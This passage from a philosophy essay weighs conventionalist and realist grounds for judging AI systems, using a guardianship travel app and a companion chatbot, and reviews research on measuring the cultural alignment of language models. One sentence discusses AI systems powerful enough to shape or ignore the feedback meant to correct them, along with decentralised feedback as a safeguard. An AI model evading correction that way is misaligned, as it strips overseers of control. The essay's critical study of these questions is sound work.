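Much of this is sensible whether or not the axiom is true. Someone who believes in objective values can accept that people won't agree on them any time soon, and support the same institutions. The charge that alignment researchers assume convergence is only partly fair. The essay's main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but his definition, which the 2024 paper quotes, allows for wishes that never converge, because it counts people's wishes only where they "cohere rather than interfere".

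For case B, the more serious difficulty is that a society can manage its conflicts by keeping some people down. The essay acknowledges that coercion, inertia and the self-interest of powerful people can make an arrangement stable. Guardianship may be stable for all these reasons. Leibo and colleagues call their view pragmatist rather than relativist, arguing that people can study techniques for managing conflict rigorously even where norms differ. But a good technique may work just as well for an unjust arrangement.

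The 2024 paper accepts that a stable norm can be bad. In a section on "pathological appropriateness", Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms against discussing politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. They also cite research showing that unrewarding tasks at work fall disproportionately on women, who volunteer and are asked more often. In their view, such norms are bad because they damage collective flourishing, which includes cooperation, adaptation and innovation. They add that when a society makes a decision about a shared AI system, it must keep the losers engaged as well as satisfy a large group of winners. A critic could reject the app in case B because it alienates the relatives. This may be a good reason, but it depends on valuing collective flourishing, which the guardians may not do.

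### Four grounds for rejecting the app

A conventionalist has other reasons to reject the app that rely less on a general goal of this kind.

The app respects the rule that guardians decide, but it may break another of the community's norms. Perhaps a guardian is supposed to listen to his relative's reasons before refusing, and the app lets him refuse with one tap. The developers could fix this by requiring a telephone call before every refusal, so this objection usually supports changing the app. It supports rejection only if guardians want the app in order to avoid that conversation.

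*No norm covers it yet.* The custom developed when guardians answered requests in person or by telephone, so it may not settle whether a guardian can keep ten years of requests in a searchable record or set the app to refuse automatically. If no norm applies, the app violates none, but the company can't claim the community's approval either. Leibo and colleagues hold that individuals acting alone cannot change what is appropriate among strangers, although deliberate collective action can. By the same reasoning, a company could not make the app appropriate just by releasing it. A defender of the app might reply that people rarely develop norms for something nobody has used. That is a reason to run a small trial, so the objection probably supports delaying a deployment more than rejecting it.

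*The app destroys a practice that people rely on.* In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) warns that AI systems built on narrow assumptions about what people value may destroy the practices that make those values meaningful. She compares them to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth, and timber production rose. But the new forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and the damage became visible only after several generations. In case B, a telephone call lets the sister plead, the brother relent and their mother intervene. The app keeps the rule about who decides but removes these chances to influence the decision. A traditionalist could object to this as strongly as a liberal, although the traditionalist would want the telephone calls back and the liberal would want guardianship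 to end.

This is probably also the best conventionalist objection to the chatbot in case A. Friendship resembles Lewis's conventions in that people keep calling friends who they expect will call back. When some users stop calling, their friends, including those who have never used the chatbot, have less reason to call them. Each user can spend an evening at home without breaking any norm, but if enough users do it often enough, the practice of calling friends may collapse.

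One objection to aligning an AI with a norm is that somebody imposed the norm without a proper process. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to give AI systems richer information about people's values, including what justifies those values. Without this information, developers may align AI with norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. Suppose a council of guardians adopted the travel rule in case B. If the community's custom is to consult everyone whom a rule will bind, the council broke that custom, and the app enforces a rule that is invalid by the community's own standards. This would justify rejecting the app, since no improvement to it would make the rule valid. But if custom allows guardians to make rules for their relatives, the process was proper by local standards. A critic who still objects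 needs an account of fair agreement that does not come from local custom.

### Criticism from within

The political theorist Michael Walzer is more optimistic about how much a critic can do with local standards. In his lectures *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, Walzer (1985) argues that critics do not have to discover or invent a morality, because they can interpret the one their society already has. He calls someone who does this a connected critic. Two of his examples, as summarised by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, are John Locke, who argued for religious toleration as a practical consequence of Protestant theology without relying on a universal right, and the biblical prophet Amos, who quarrelled with his own people about how they lived.

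Walzer also explains why critics usually have something to interpret. People with power want those they rule to accept it, so they claim that it serves everyone's interests. This claim commits them to a standard they can fail to meet. If guardians tell their relatives that supervision keeps them safe, a critic can ask how often unsupervised trips end badly, and whether guardians refuse more requests when they need someone at home to cook.

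But the guardians might meet the standard. Perhaps the roads really are dangerous, and the guardians refuse only when the danger is serious. A critic who thinks adults may take their own risks would still object, but she may find no support in the local tradition. If she does find some, a guardian may answer that she has misread the tradition and that it values obedience more than safety. Both are then connected critics, and a conventionalist has to explain, without going outside the tradition, what makes one interpretation better than the other.

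The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues draws on a later work of Walzer's to make a related point about outsiders. People learn their own society's morality as a whole, and breaking a purely local rule can feel just as bad as breaking one that every society shares. An outsider who is certain that adults should be free to travel therefore can't tell from her certainty whether the guardians have any reason to agree with her. (The same applies to the guardians' certainty that she is wrong.)

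### The reformer

Suppose a relative says that guardianship over adults is wrong in itself, even when guardians are careful and kind. If "wrong" means "contrary to our norms", she is mistaken, as she would be under agent's-group relativism.

A follower of Walzer can reply that reformers often do appeal to something their society believes. This reply works for many reformers, but only if their society already holds a belief that supports the reform. It seems odd that whether slavery was wrong should depend on what else the slave-owners believed.

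A better reply is that the reformer can know the current norm and still propose a different one. By Lewis's definition, a convention always has an alternative, so the fact that everybody asks permission does not show that they should continue. In the payoff table, switching to the custom of giving notice would raise the sister's payoff by 4 and lower her brother's by 1.

I think this describes what reformers do quite accurately, but the dispute is then about what makes one convention better than another. Total payoff is one possible standard and collective flourishing is another, but neither is a convention of the community in case B. The moderate conventionalists mentioned earlier, who think a practice creates duties only if it is justified, can side with the reformer, but for them whether the app is acceptable depends on the justification as well as the convention.

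### Several communities at once

The numbered argument refers to the norms of the users' culture, as though each user belonged to only one culture. A woman in case B may belong to the town, a profession, a religious congregation and a circle of relatives who cover for one another's absences. An app that fits the town's norms helps to break the relatives' norm of covering for one another.

Leibo and colleagues see advantages in this overlap. They cite Walzer's hypothesis that people with more complex identities find common ground with opponents more easily, so a society of such people has less conflict. A guardian and a relative who sing in the same choir may be able to discuss the app more calmly than two strangers.

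Despite the overlap, the developers must still decide which norms the app should follow. Under the 2025 essay's proposal, communities can customise their systems while "respecting broader societal constraints", which seems to give the larger society priority. The app is then ruled out if national law protects an adult's freedom to travel, but if the law requires a guardian's consent, the circle of relatives is overruled again. Supporters of human rights appeal to an even more widely shared standard, which may produce a better answer in case B. But if that standard's authority comes only from the number of people who share it, it is unclear why the larger group's norms should always take priority.

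### Norms that a deployment creates

A widely used system could also create the norms by which people later judge it. Suppose the community in case B has no settled rule about short trips. The app requires a request for any trip over five kilometres, a threshold its developers chose arbitrarily. A few years later, guardians expect a request for every such trip and suspect that a relative who doesn't send one is hiding something. The company then surveys the community and finds that the app closely fits the norms it helped create.

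This is a conjecture about how norms form, not a finding about any deployed system. It follows naturally from the idea that people reproduce conventions because of precedent, since a precedent can take hold even if it began as a software default. This case differs from one in which a system changes what its users want, since the relatives may dislike the new rule as much as ever but comply because everyone else does.

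An app can also make an existing norm harder to challenge. In the payoff table, suppose the sister is unsure whether her brother would accept a notice. It is worth giving one if she thinks he is more than 30 per cent likely to accept it. Now suppose the app tells the whole family whenever someone leaves without permission, so that she loses 8 instead of 4 if her brother expected a request. She then needs to think he is more than 50 per cent likely to accept. Fewer relatives will take the risk, so fewer will find out that their guardians would have agreed.

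Leibo and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems became powerful enough to shape or ignore the feedback that is supposed to correct them. They propose making feedback decentralised and robust, so that it grows stronger when somebody tries to manipulate it. This could help in case B if some of the feedback came from people beyond the app's influence, such as relatives who had moved away. They do not explain how to build such a mechanism, and it would be hardest to build where nearly everyone already uses the system.

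A conventionalist could choose to judge the app only by the norms that existed before it arrived. The company could then not defend the app by citing norms it had created. But this rule would also count against any technology that helped people escape a bad custom. If the guardians had always forbidden private telephone calls, the rule would have counted against the relatives' first mobile phones.

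### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy had to deal with this problem. In "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004), she argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the context in which it takes place. A patient expects her doctor to know about her symptoms, but it would violate those norms for the doctor to tell her employer. (Leibo and colleagues adopt this view of privacy, because the systems they propose would need a lot of personal information to understand their setting.)

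Nissenbaum's later book, *Privacy in Context* (2010), describes a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If a new technology changes any of these in a way that departs from established norms, there is a presumption against it. The table applies this to case B, assuming that the company stores every request.

| | By telephone | Through the app |
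|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The relative | The relative |
| Sender | The relative | The relative |
| Recipient | The guardian | The guardian and the company |
| Kind of information | Where she wants to go and why | The same, plus a dated history of her requests |
| Terms | She tells him in conversation, before the trip | She submits it before the trip, and the company keeps it |

The comparison identifies a real problem, but the company could fix it by deleting each request once the guardian has answered it. The flow would then be much the same as before, and the test would give no further reason to object. A test that only compares new practices with established ones tends to favour whatever people already do.

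Nissenbaum recognised that this made her theory conservative, and she added a way to evaluate norms. Established norms get the benefit of the doubt, but people can overturn them for good reasons. To decide, they compare the old and new practices by the harm they cause and their effects on values such as freedom, autonomy and equality. They also ask how well each practice serves the purposes of its context. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves health by encouraging patients to be frank.

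This step lets a critic reject the app and also criticise the telephone calls, because both limit the relatives' autonomy. However, the community may not value autonomy in adults who have guardians. The purposes of the context are closer to what a conventionalist can accept, since a community has some say in what its families are for. But if its members think that families exist partly to maintain obedience, the app serves that purpose efficiently. Comparing practices with norms is a good way to notice that a technology has changed something, but judging whether the change is acceptable requires values that the norms may not supply.

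### Measuring whether a system fits a culture

Even someone who thinks AI should be aligned to cultural norms needs evidence that a system follows them. Researchers usually look for it by giving a language model questions from international surveys and comparing its answers with those of people in various countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this method: that a model's cultural leanings stay the same when the question format changes, that its leanings on a few issues predict its leanings on others, and that prompts can make it answer like people from a particular culture. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced with newer ones.

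To test whether models' answers were stable, Khan and colleagues asked them 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the full text. Neither change should affect what someone thinks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. The models' apparent preferences changed on several dimensions when the models had to give reasons before rating.

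The other two assumptions did no better. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six about as well as random groups would. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so the problem lies partly with the dimensions. When they prompted models to answer as people from a given country would, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Optimising the prompts reduced this to 1.94 times, so people from another country still gave closer answers, on average, than the models did.

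Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to favour one or the other, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when it was allowed to. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to break their own results, though they do not conclude that such evaluations are worthless.

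Later work has found similar instability. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four fairly small models. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled many answers, its mean squared difference from Americans' answers was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When he took only its most probable output, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

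He also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated in the way people's are. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. By this measure, the Mistral model that matched Americans so well on average differed from them more than any two national populations in the comparison differed from each other.

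Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate cultural differences from noise. They gave 12 models ten survey questions and calculated, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is how much the answers vary when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much they vary across 30 rewordings, and σ_culture is how much the average answers vary between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases, or 42 per cent. Merely changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

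The 42 per cent figure probably makes the measurements look somewhat worse than they are. Adding the two sources of noise assumes the worst about how they combine. If they were 0.5 and 0.6 and the signal were 1, adding them would give a ratio of 1.1, but the usual formula for independent sources would give 0.78. Also, the "signal" is the difference between models, so models that all answered like Swedes would have a high ratio even if the survey placed them correctly. One broad finding held up, which is that all ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the self-expression half, where many Western countries lie. The other two refused to answer too many questions to be placed. It seems safer to say that current models lean Western than to say which country a particular model resembles.

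*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tests cultural fit by assessing whether models' replies to 1,500 test items are helpful, harmless and honest. The items cover 30 areas of culture, based on a UNESCO classification. The paper reports that models fine-tuned on cultural material had 18 per cent fewer cultural failures. Assessing replies is closer to how people use a chatbot than a survey is. This matters because the values researchers elicit from a model correlate only weakly with how it behaves in situations that involve those values, according to a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues summarised in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles* (2026).

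None of these tests would show that the app in case B fits its community's norms. The app has no opinions to survey, and a national average would combine the guardians' answers with the relatives'. Bicchieri's account suggests that the company could more usefully ask relatives whether they would still request permission if the others stopped, or if nobody minded. If most said no, the norm would be real and the app would fit it, but those relatives would be following it only because of what they expect from everyone else.

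## Realism about values and the claim that everyone could be wrong

Suppose the company in the variant of case B asks the relatives whether they would still request permission if nobody minded, and all of them say yes. They follow the custom because they believe in it, and their guardians agree with them. A realist can accept these answers and still hold that the app is wrong. If value does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, a whole community can be mistaken about how to treat its members.

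Realism about values implies by definition that everyone could be wrong. Some anti-realists also say that everyone could be wrong, but they have to explain how. Realism, however, implies only that the app could be wrong. A guardian who is also a realist may think that obedience to one's family is good whatever people abroad believe, and that the outsider who condemns the app is mistaken.

### Naturalist and non-naturalist realism

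Realists disagree about what sort of fact makes something wrong. Naturalists think that moral facts are part of the natural world that the sciences study. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton begins with what is good for one person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, whether or not he ever wants them.

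Railton extends this to morality by taking a social point of view. Roughly, an arrangement is right if it would be rational to approve of it with full information and everyone's interests counting equally. He adds that discounting some people's interests tends to cause discontent, which puts pressure on a society to change. Moral facts can therefore help to explain events, as other natural facts do.

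Railton would judge the app by whether the adults at home would want to be free to travel if they fully understood their situation, and by how that interest compares with the guardians'. Everyone in the community could be wrong about this, so their unanimous approval in the variant doesn't settle the question. But if the adults would still want supervision when fully informed, Railton has little basis for calling the app wrong. He also has to explain what full information involves, a familiar difficulty for any view that relies on idealised preferences.

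David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) defends "robust realism", the non-naturalist view that some truths about what we should do are objective and do not reduce to natural facts. One of his examples is that we should not humiliate other people. On this view, the app could be wrong even if every adult in the community would choose it with full information, perhaps because it is degrading for one adult to need another's permission to leave town. Psychologists could find out how the adults feel about asking permission, but their findings alone would not show whether the arrangement was wrong.

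In a shorter essay, *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch argues that most people are already committed to moral objectivity. One of his tests asks whether a claim would still be true if people's beliefs and practices were different. Smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it was healthy, but a style of hat would stop being unfashionable if everyone wore it. In the case of the app, someone who thinks that confining capable adults would be wrong even if everybody approved of it is treating its wrongness more like the danger of smoking than the style of a hat. The test shows what people are committed to, but Enoch accepts that his tests do not prove that morality is objective. Religious believers also take their claims to be objective, and that does not show that the claims are true.

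### The argument from impartiality

Enoch's book argues against views that make morality depend on people's preferences or attitudes. In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain the argument with two disputes. In the first, two people have decided to spend the evening together, but one wants to play tennis and the other to see a film. It would be wrong for either to insist, and they should flip a coin or take turns. In the second, two researchers are planning an experiment on animals. One method causes serious suffering and is slightly cheaper than the other, which causes none. One researcher objects to the suffering, and her colleague thinks it doesn't matter. It seems that she does not have to settle this by flipping a coin.

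The argument has three premises:

1. If two people are in conflict only because they have different preferences, they should find an even-handed solution, and it is wrong for either to insist on getting their way. Enoch calls this principle Impartiality.
2. If moral judgements were a matter of people's preferences or attitudes, then moral conflicts would be conflicts of this kind, and Impartiality would apply to them.
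3. But someone who is right about a serious wrong may stand her ground.
4. So moral judgements are not just a matter of people's preferences or attitudes.

Enoch thinks moral disputes resemble factual ones in this respect. If two people have to defuse a bomb and one correctly believes they should cut the red wire, she should not agree to toss a coin between red and blue. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a moral example, in which two people find a stray dog and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it.

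Suppose two directors run the company in case B. If they disagree about the colour of the app's logo, they can take turns choosing. But suppose 100 guardians want to buy the app, and one director thinks selling it to them would wrong their relatives. The other proposes a coin toss, or a compromise in which they sell it to 50 of the guardians. If the first director is right, the compromise still wrongs the relatives of those 50 guardians, and it seems odd to tell her that fairness to her colleague requires it.

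In practice, a larger board would probably vote on both the logo and the sale. Voting gives each director an equal say, so it looks like an even-handed way to settle a moral conflict, which premise 3 says she may refuse. Enoch can reply that people often have practical reasons to compromise, even over facts, and that a director who loses the vote may still think the sale wrong and resign. This reply is good, but it means that the way people settle disputes about deployment gives little support to premise 3, since a board that thought morality was a matter of preference might vote the same way.

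The argument also gives the directors little help in deciding which of them should yield. In the factual cases, Enoch claims only that someone may stand her ground when she is both correct and better justified than the other person, and the guardians and their critics each think they meet both conditions.

### Objections to the argument

Most of the published criticism concerns premise 1. Enoch admits that Impartiality has exceptions, that the exceptions might outnumber the cases where it holds, and that he has no general account of when it holds. Manne and Sobel's *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* gives several cases where Impartiality seems not to hold. If you have two watches and want to keep both, you don't owe one to someone who has none and wants one of yours. If one person wishes there were more stars in the sky and another likes the sky as it is, neither has a duty to become indifferent.

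Enoch could restrict the principle to cases where people have already decided to do something together, like the pair who want to spend the evening together. Manne and Sobel find Impartiality plausible there. But then the argument shows only that moral disputes differ from this small group of preference disputes, not from preference disputes in general. Manne and Sobel also suspect that people in these cases ought to compromise because they both want to cooperate (someone who refuses to compromise about tennis risks spending the evening alone), and not because their conflict is one of preference.

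In conversation, Enoch answered that we can remove this risk by imagining that one person can dictate what they both do. Manne and Sobel reply that dictating to a friend is objectionable, since people should not control one another's permissible choices. Enoch's book also considers the risk to the friendship, and sets it aside by imagining a friend too forgetful to remember who insisted. Manne and Sobel reply that taking advantage of a friend's bad memory isn't nice either.

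According to Manne and Sobel, Enoch prefers a different defence, which is that conflicts of preference always create some pressure towards impartiality, but stronger considerations often hide it. They object that he gives no evidence for this and that it is hard to believe in the case of the stars.

Manne and Sobel also argue that the contrast between moral and preference disputes shrinks when the cases are otherwise similar. Suppose two people agree that the most important thing is to save a child, which they can do only by acting together. They disagree about which of two equally reliable methods is morally slightly better, and discussion has not helped. They should surely toss a coin, although their disagreement is moral. Conversely, if one person's preference is well informed and the other's is not, there seems to be less need to treat the two preferences equally. Enoch replied that two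 conflicting beliefs cannot both be correct, whereas two conflicting preferences can both reflect what people really want. Manne and Sobel accept this but answer that his factual cases also depend on one person being better justified than the other, so a fair comparison needs one preference to be better grounded.

The rescue example is relevant to the directors. If they both think the relatives must be able to travel, and disagree only about whether a redesigned app should allow appeals to a court or to an elder, they can reasonably compromise. The case for standing firm depends on how serious the alleged wrong is, not only on the dispute being moral.

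Björnsson and Francén Olinder attack the argument differently. They accept, at least provisionally, that moral and preference disputes call for different responses, but they explain the difference without relying on realism. On their account, to think an action right is to think that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. Someone who insists on tennis gives her own preference extra weight because it is hers. The researcher who opposes animal suffering does not, because her judgement about the experiment already takes her colleague's wishes into account. An anti-realist who thinks that moral attitudes help people to cooperate would expect this difference. People need such attitudes to settle clashes of preference, so they cannot treat the attitudes as more preferences to compromise between.

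This explanation seems at least as good as Enoch's. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *shameless realism goes robust*, Enoch acknowledges that some opponents of robust realism say they can accommodate the difference. The argument is therefore better at ruling out the crude view that selling the app is like choosing ice cream than at establishing realism.

Even if that argument succeeded, it would not show that moral facts are non-natural. The legal philosopher José Juan Moreso defends one of Enoch's arguments as a strong case for moral objectivity, but finds his arguments for non-naturalism inconclusive. Enoch's main argument for non-naturalism is a second one, about deliberation. When a director asks herself whether to sell the app, she is trying to discover an answer, not invent one. Enoch thinks this commits her to truths about what she has reason to do. Since nobody can reasonably give up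 deliberating, he concludes that we are justified in believing in such truths. He compares this to inference to the best explanation, which we are justified in relying on because we cannot reasonably give up trying to explain things.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that the director needs only a standard that does not depend on her present deliberation. For example, she might ask which decision would make people happiest. The answer does not depend on what she wants, although her caring about happiness does. She can be wrong about the answer even if there is no further, non-natural fact.

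### Finding out which values are true

Even if realism is true, someone who wants to reject the app needs to know which things are bad, and they can't learn that from the evidence developers usually collect. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that records of people's choices cannot determine what AI systems ought to value. The same choice can have many motives, and more data about choices would not show which of them were right. For example, a guardian's log might show that he refused 40 requests, but not whether he should have refused any.

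Spizzirri considers whether realism would solve this problem, since sufficiently rich data might track objective moral facts. He replies that realists disagree radically about what those facts are, and that nobody has explained how developers could tell whether a system had learned the facts or only the biases of the people it learned from. On his account, realism makes alignment a problem of estimation. To estimate somebody's height from photographs, we need some photographs of people whose height we already know. Similarly, to estimate moral truth from behaviour, a developer would need some moral judgements she already knows to be correct, and the behaviour cannot supply them.

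Benchmarks for ethical AI raise a related difficulty. A benchmark combines a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Some researchers have used versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people by sacrificing one, to test how a self-driving car should behave. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that philosophers designed these cases to reveal disagreements. Most people say they would divert a trolley towards one person to save five, but not push someone in front of it. A utilitarian would do both, while a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push. Anyone who marks one answer as correct assumes that a correct answer exists, and LaCroix and Luccioni argue that AI researchers are not usually entitled to that assumption.

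They may overstate how much a benchmark has to assume. An examiner can score a driving test against the highway code without believing that the code is objectively true, and developers could score a system against published principles in the same way. If they called the high scorers "ethical", they would only have to say by whose principles. Realism would not be enough to justify a benchmark either, because somebody would still have to know the right answers.

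LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics". Values, they say, are unambiguously relative, so the word prompts people to ask whose values a system follows. This question is useful in the basic version of case B, where the app follows the guardians' values. In the variant, the app follows everybody's values, and a realist critic still has an objection that she cannot express by asking this question.

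### The evolutionary challenge

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that realists could know moral truths. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, so most people now think they have special reasons to care for their children. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, people's values could be mostly right only by an extraordinary coincidence. If selection favoured people who grasped the truth, realists have to explain why grasping it helped them survive. The simpler explanation is that caring for children led to more descendants, whether or not it was objectively good.

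Dale and Saad (2024) explain the reasoning in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it.

Enoch replies that survival and reproduction are good, at least for the most part. Selection favoured creatures who believed this, because acting on the belief helped them survive. Since the belief is also true, the match between what people believe and what is good is not a mysterious coincidence. Björnsson and Francén Olinder accept this explanation of the match but think it misses what worries people. On Enoch's view, moral facts play no part in producing our moral beliefs, so we would find the same judgements plausible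 whether or not they were true. Enoch answers that we should reject any theory of knowledge that implies nobody can know racist discrimination is unjust.

That reply is reasonable for judgements that nearly everyone is confident about, but it helps less in case B. We cannot infer from the claim that survival is good whether adults should be free to travel without permission. If evolution influenced attitudes to this at all, it could have encouraged the wish to control relatives as easily as the wish to escape control.

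Dale and Saad examine what such arguments would mean for AI alignment. Their most extreme example, the Ambitious EDA ("evolutionary debunking argument"), holds that people's values come from evolution and do not track moral truths, and are therefore deeply, universally and irremediably mistaken. This goes further than the pill example, which shows that a belief is unjustified but not that it is false. Dale and Saad doubt arguments of this scope, but they imagine an engineer with correct values who has misleading evidence that the argument is sound. Intuitively, it is not true that she should align her system with her values. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not solve her problem, because her belief that it should do so is another value judgement.

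If evolution has undermined all the engineer's values, including her reasons for caution and any objection she had to the app, she cannot use that argument to justify not deploying the system. The argument discredits everyone's values equally, so it gives no reason to side with the critic over the guardian.

More limited debunking arguments could favour one side. Some philosophers argue that evolution discredits selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone, and others use a similar argument against favouring humans over animals. A critic of the app might try to show that guardians' beliefs come from a tendency to control family members that has nothing to do with the family's good. She would have to make sure that her argument did not also discredit warranted beliefs. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to discard values with tribal origins might also discard warranted beliefs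 about the importance of friends and family, and a critic of the chatbot in case A relies on those beliefs.

Giving up realism may not solve the problem. Dale and Saad note that the claim that moral facts depend on our attitudes is itself supposed to be true independently of our attitudes, so evolution might have distorted our judgement about it too. And if moral facts are whatever people would accept after informed reflection, people might abandon a value once they learned where it came from.

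If debunking arguments reduce people's confidence in their moral views without destroying it, those people still have to decide what to do. Suppose the company is 70 per cent confident that the app is acceptable and 30 per cent confident that it is a serious wrong. Selling it would do 10 units of good in the first case and 100 units of harm in the second. One approach, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow the moral view one finds most credible, which permits the sale. Another is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and calculate the expected value, which is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the company should not sell. The second approach accounts for how bad a mistake would be, but it needs a common unit for comparing one moral view's harms with another's benefits, and it is unclear where that unit comes from.

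Dale and Saad's own proposal is a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, one playing a utilitarian, one a believer in strict moral duties and one a defender of common-sense morality. A company could apply the same rule and sell a product only if advisers with very different moral views all approved. In the variant, one adviser who valued personal freedom could block the app, although nobody in the community objected. But a traditionalist adviser could also block a chatbot that told the relatives about their legal rights. The rule favours doing nothing, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach loses much of its appeal when inaction is dangerous, as it can be for a car on a motorway.

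### Who may impose true values

Someone could know that the app was wrong and still lack the right to stop people using it. Gabriel (2020) points out that developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, and considers what would happen if somebody discovered the true moral theory. Other people would probably still disagree with it, so designers who built it into their systems would be imposing it on them. He fears that trying to encode the true morality in powerful technologies could lead to domination.

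The seriousness of this worry depends on what the realist proposes to do. If she works for the company and persuades it not to sell the app, the guardians keep everything they had before, including their telephones. If she is a regulator and bans an app that everyone in the community wants, she imposes her judgement on all of them. If she secretly designs the app to approve every request, she both imposes her judgement on them and deceives them. A realist can consistently support the first action and oppose the other two.

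In the basic version of case B, leaving the community alone does not avoid domination, because the guardians already impose their values on relatives who object, and the app helps them do so. In the variant, where nobody objects, the worry about domination counts more clearly against the outsider, and she needs a reason to interfere besides being right.

### Not knowing what powerful AI should do

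Uncertainty about values can also be an argument against building an AI system in the first place. Some people who want to halt the development of very powerful AI reason roughly as follows:

1. Engineers may learn how to make a powerful AI system pursue whatever goals its operators intend.
2. Nobody knows what goals such a system ought to have.
3. The more powerful the system is, the more harm a small mistake in its goals could do.
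4. So nobody should give goals to a very powerful system, and therefore nobody should build one yet.

On this view, governments should agree on a binding global moratorium while people make progress in moral philosophy.

The argument requires only that operators could be wrong about which goals are right. Realism allows for this, but so do most other accounts of value, because they also leave people something to be ignorant of. A constructivist may not know what the correct procedure of reasoning would yield, and a relativist may not know what her own society's standards imply for technology it has never encountered. The argument fails only against someone who thinks the operators' goals are right simply because the operators hold them.

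Realism may even make it harder to say when the moratorium should end. Suppose the right goals would be worth 100, the wrong goals would be worth −1,000, and the operators have a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong ones. The expected value of building the system now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If a few decades of reflection reduced the chance of error to 5 per cent, building it then would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, minus whatever people lost by waiting. But if reflection left the chance at 10 per cent, the system would still not be worth building, and the moratorium would have to be permanent. A realist who takes Street's challenge seriously has some reason to fear that reflection would not help. A constructivist can be more hopeful, since she thinks the right kind of reflection determines what is valuable.

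Step 2 is also too strong. People know a good deal about what a powerful system should not do, such as kill them, and the question is whether they know enough to make a particular system safe. A defender of the argument can weaken the premise to say that nobody knows enough, but then the conclusion depends on how precise the goals have to be and whether people could correct a mistake later. It also depends on the alternative to deployment, in which people would keep making important decisions with the same incomplete moral knowledge, although with less power to make their mistakes permanent.

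Even if the operators of such a system knew the true values, they could still use it to impose those values on everyone else, so Gabriel's worry about domination would remain.

The argument barely applies to either test case. A travel app or a companion chatbot is not powerful enough for a small error in its goals to be catastrophic. Critics of these systems also usually claim to know what is wrong with them, which differs from not knowing what the systems should do.

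### A floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) also want standards that go beyond preferences, but they think people know enough to set some now. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" for all AI systems. A system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it cannot do all of this at once, it should refuse the request.

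Above the floor, they want systems to adapt to local culture, including conventions such as language, date formats and dietary defaults. They also accept differences on substantive questions where reasonable people disagree, such as how far to put family before individual ambition. They reject adaptation to values that violate the floor.

To support the claim that everyone could be wrong, Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that widespread preferences can be harmful. UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that followed local opinion would endorse hitting children wherever most parents approve of it. Kazeev and Phan also cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said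 that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. They regard such habits as rational responses to bad institutions rather than character flaws. But an AI that helped people follow those habits would strengthen the institutions that made them necessary.

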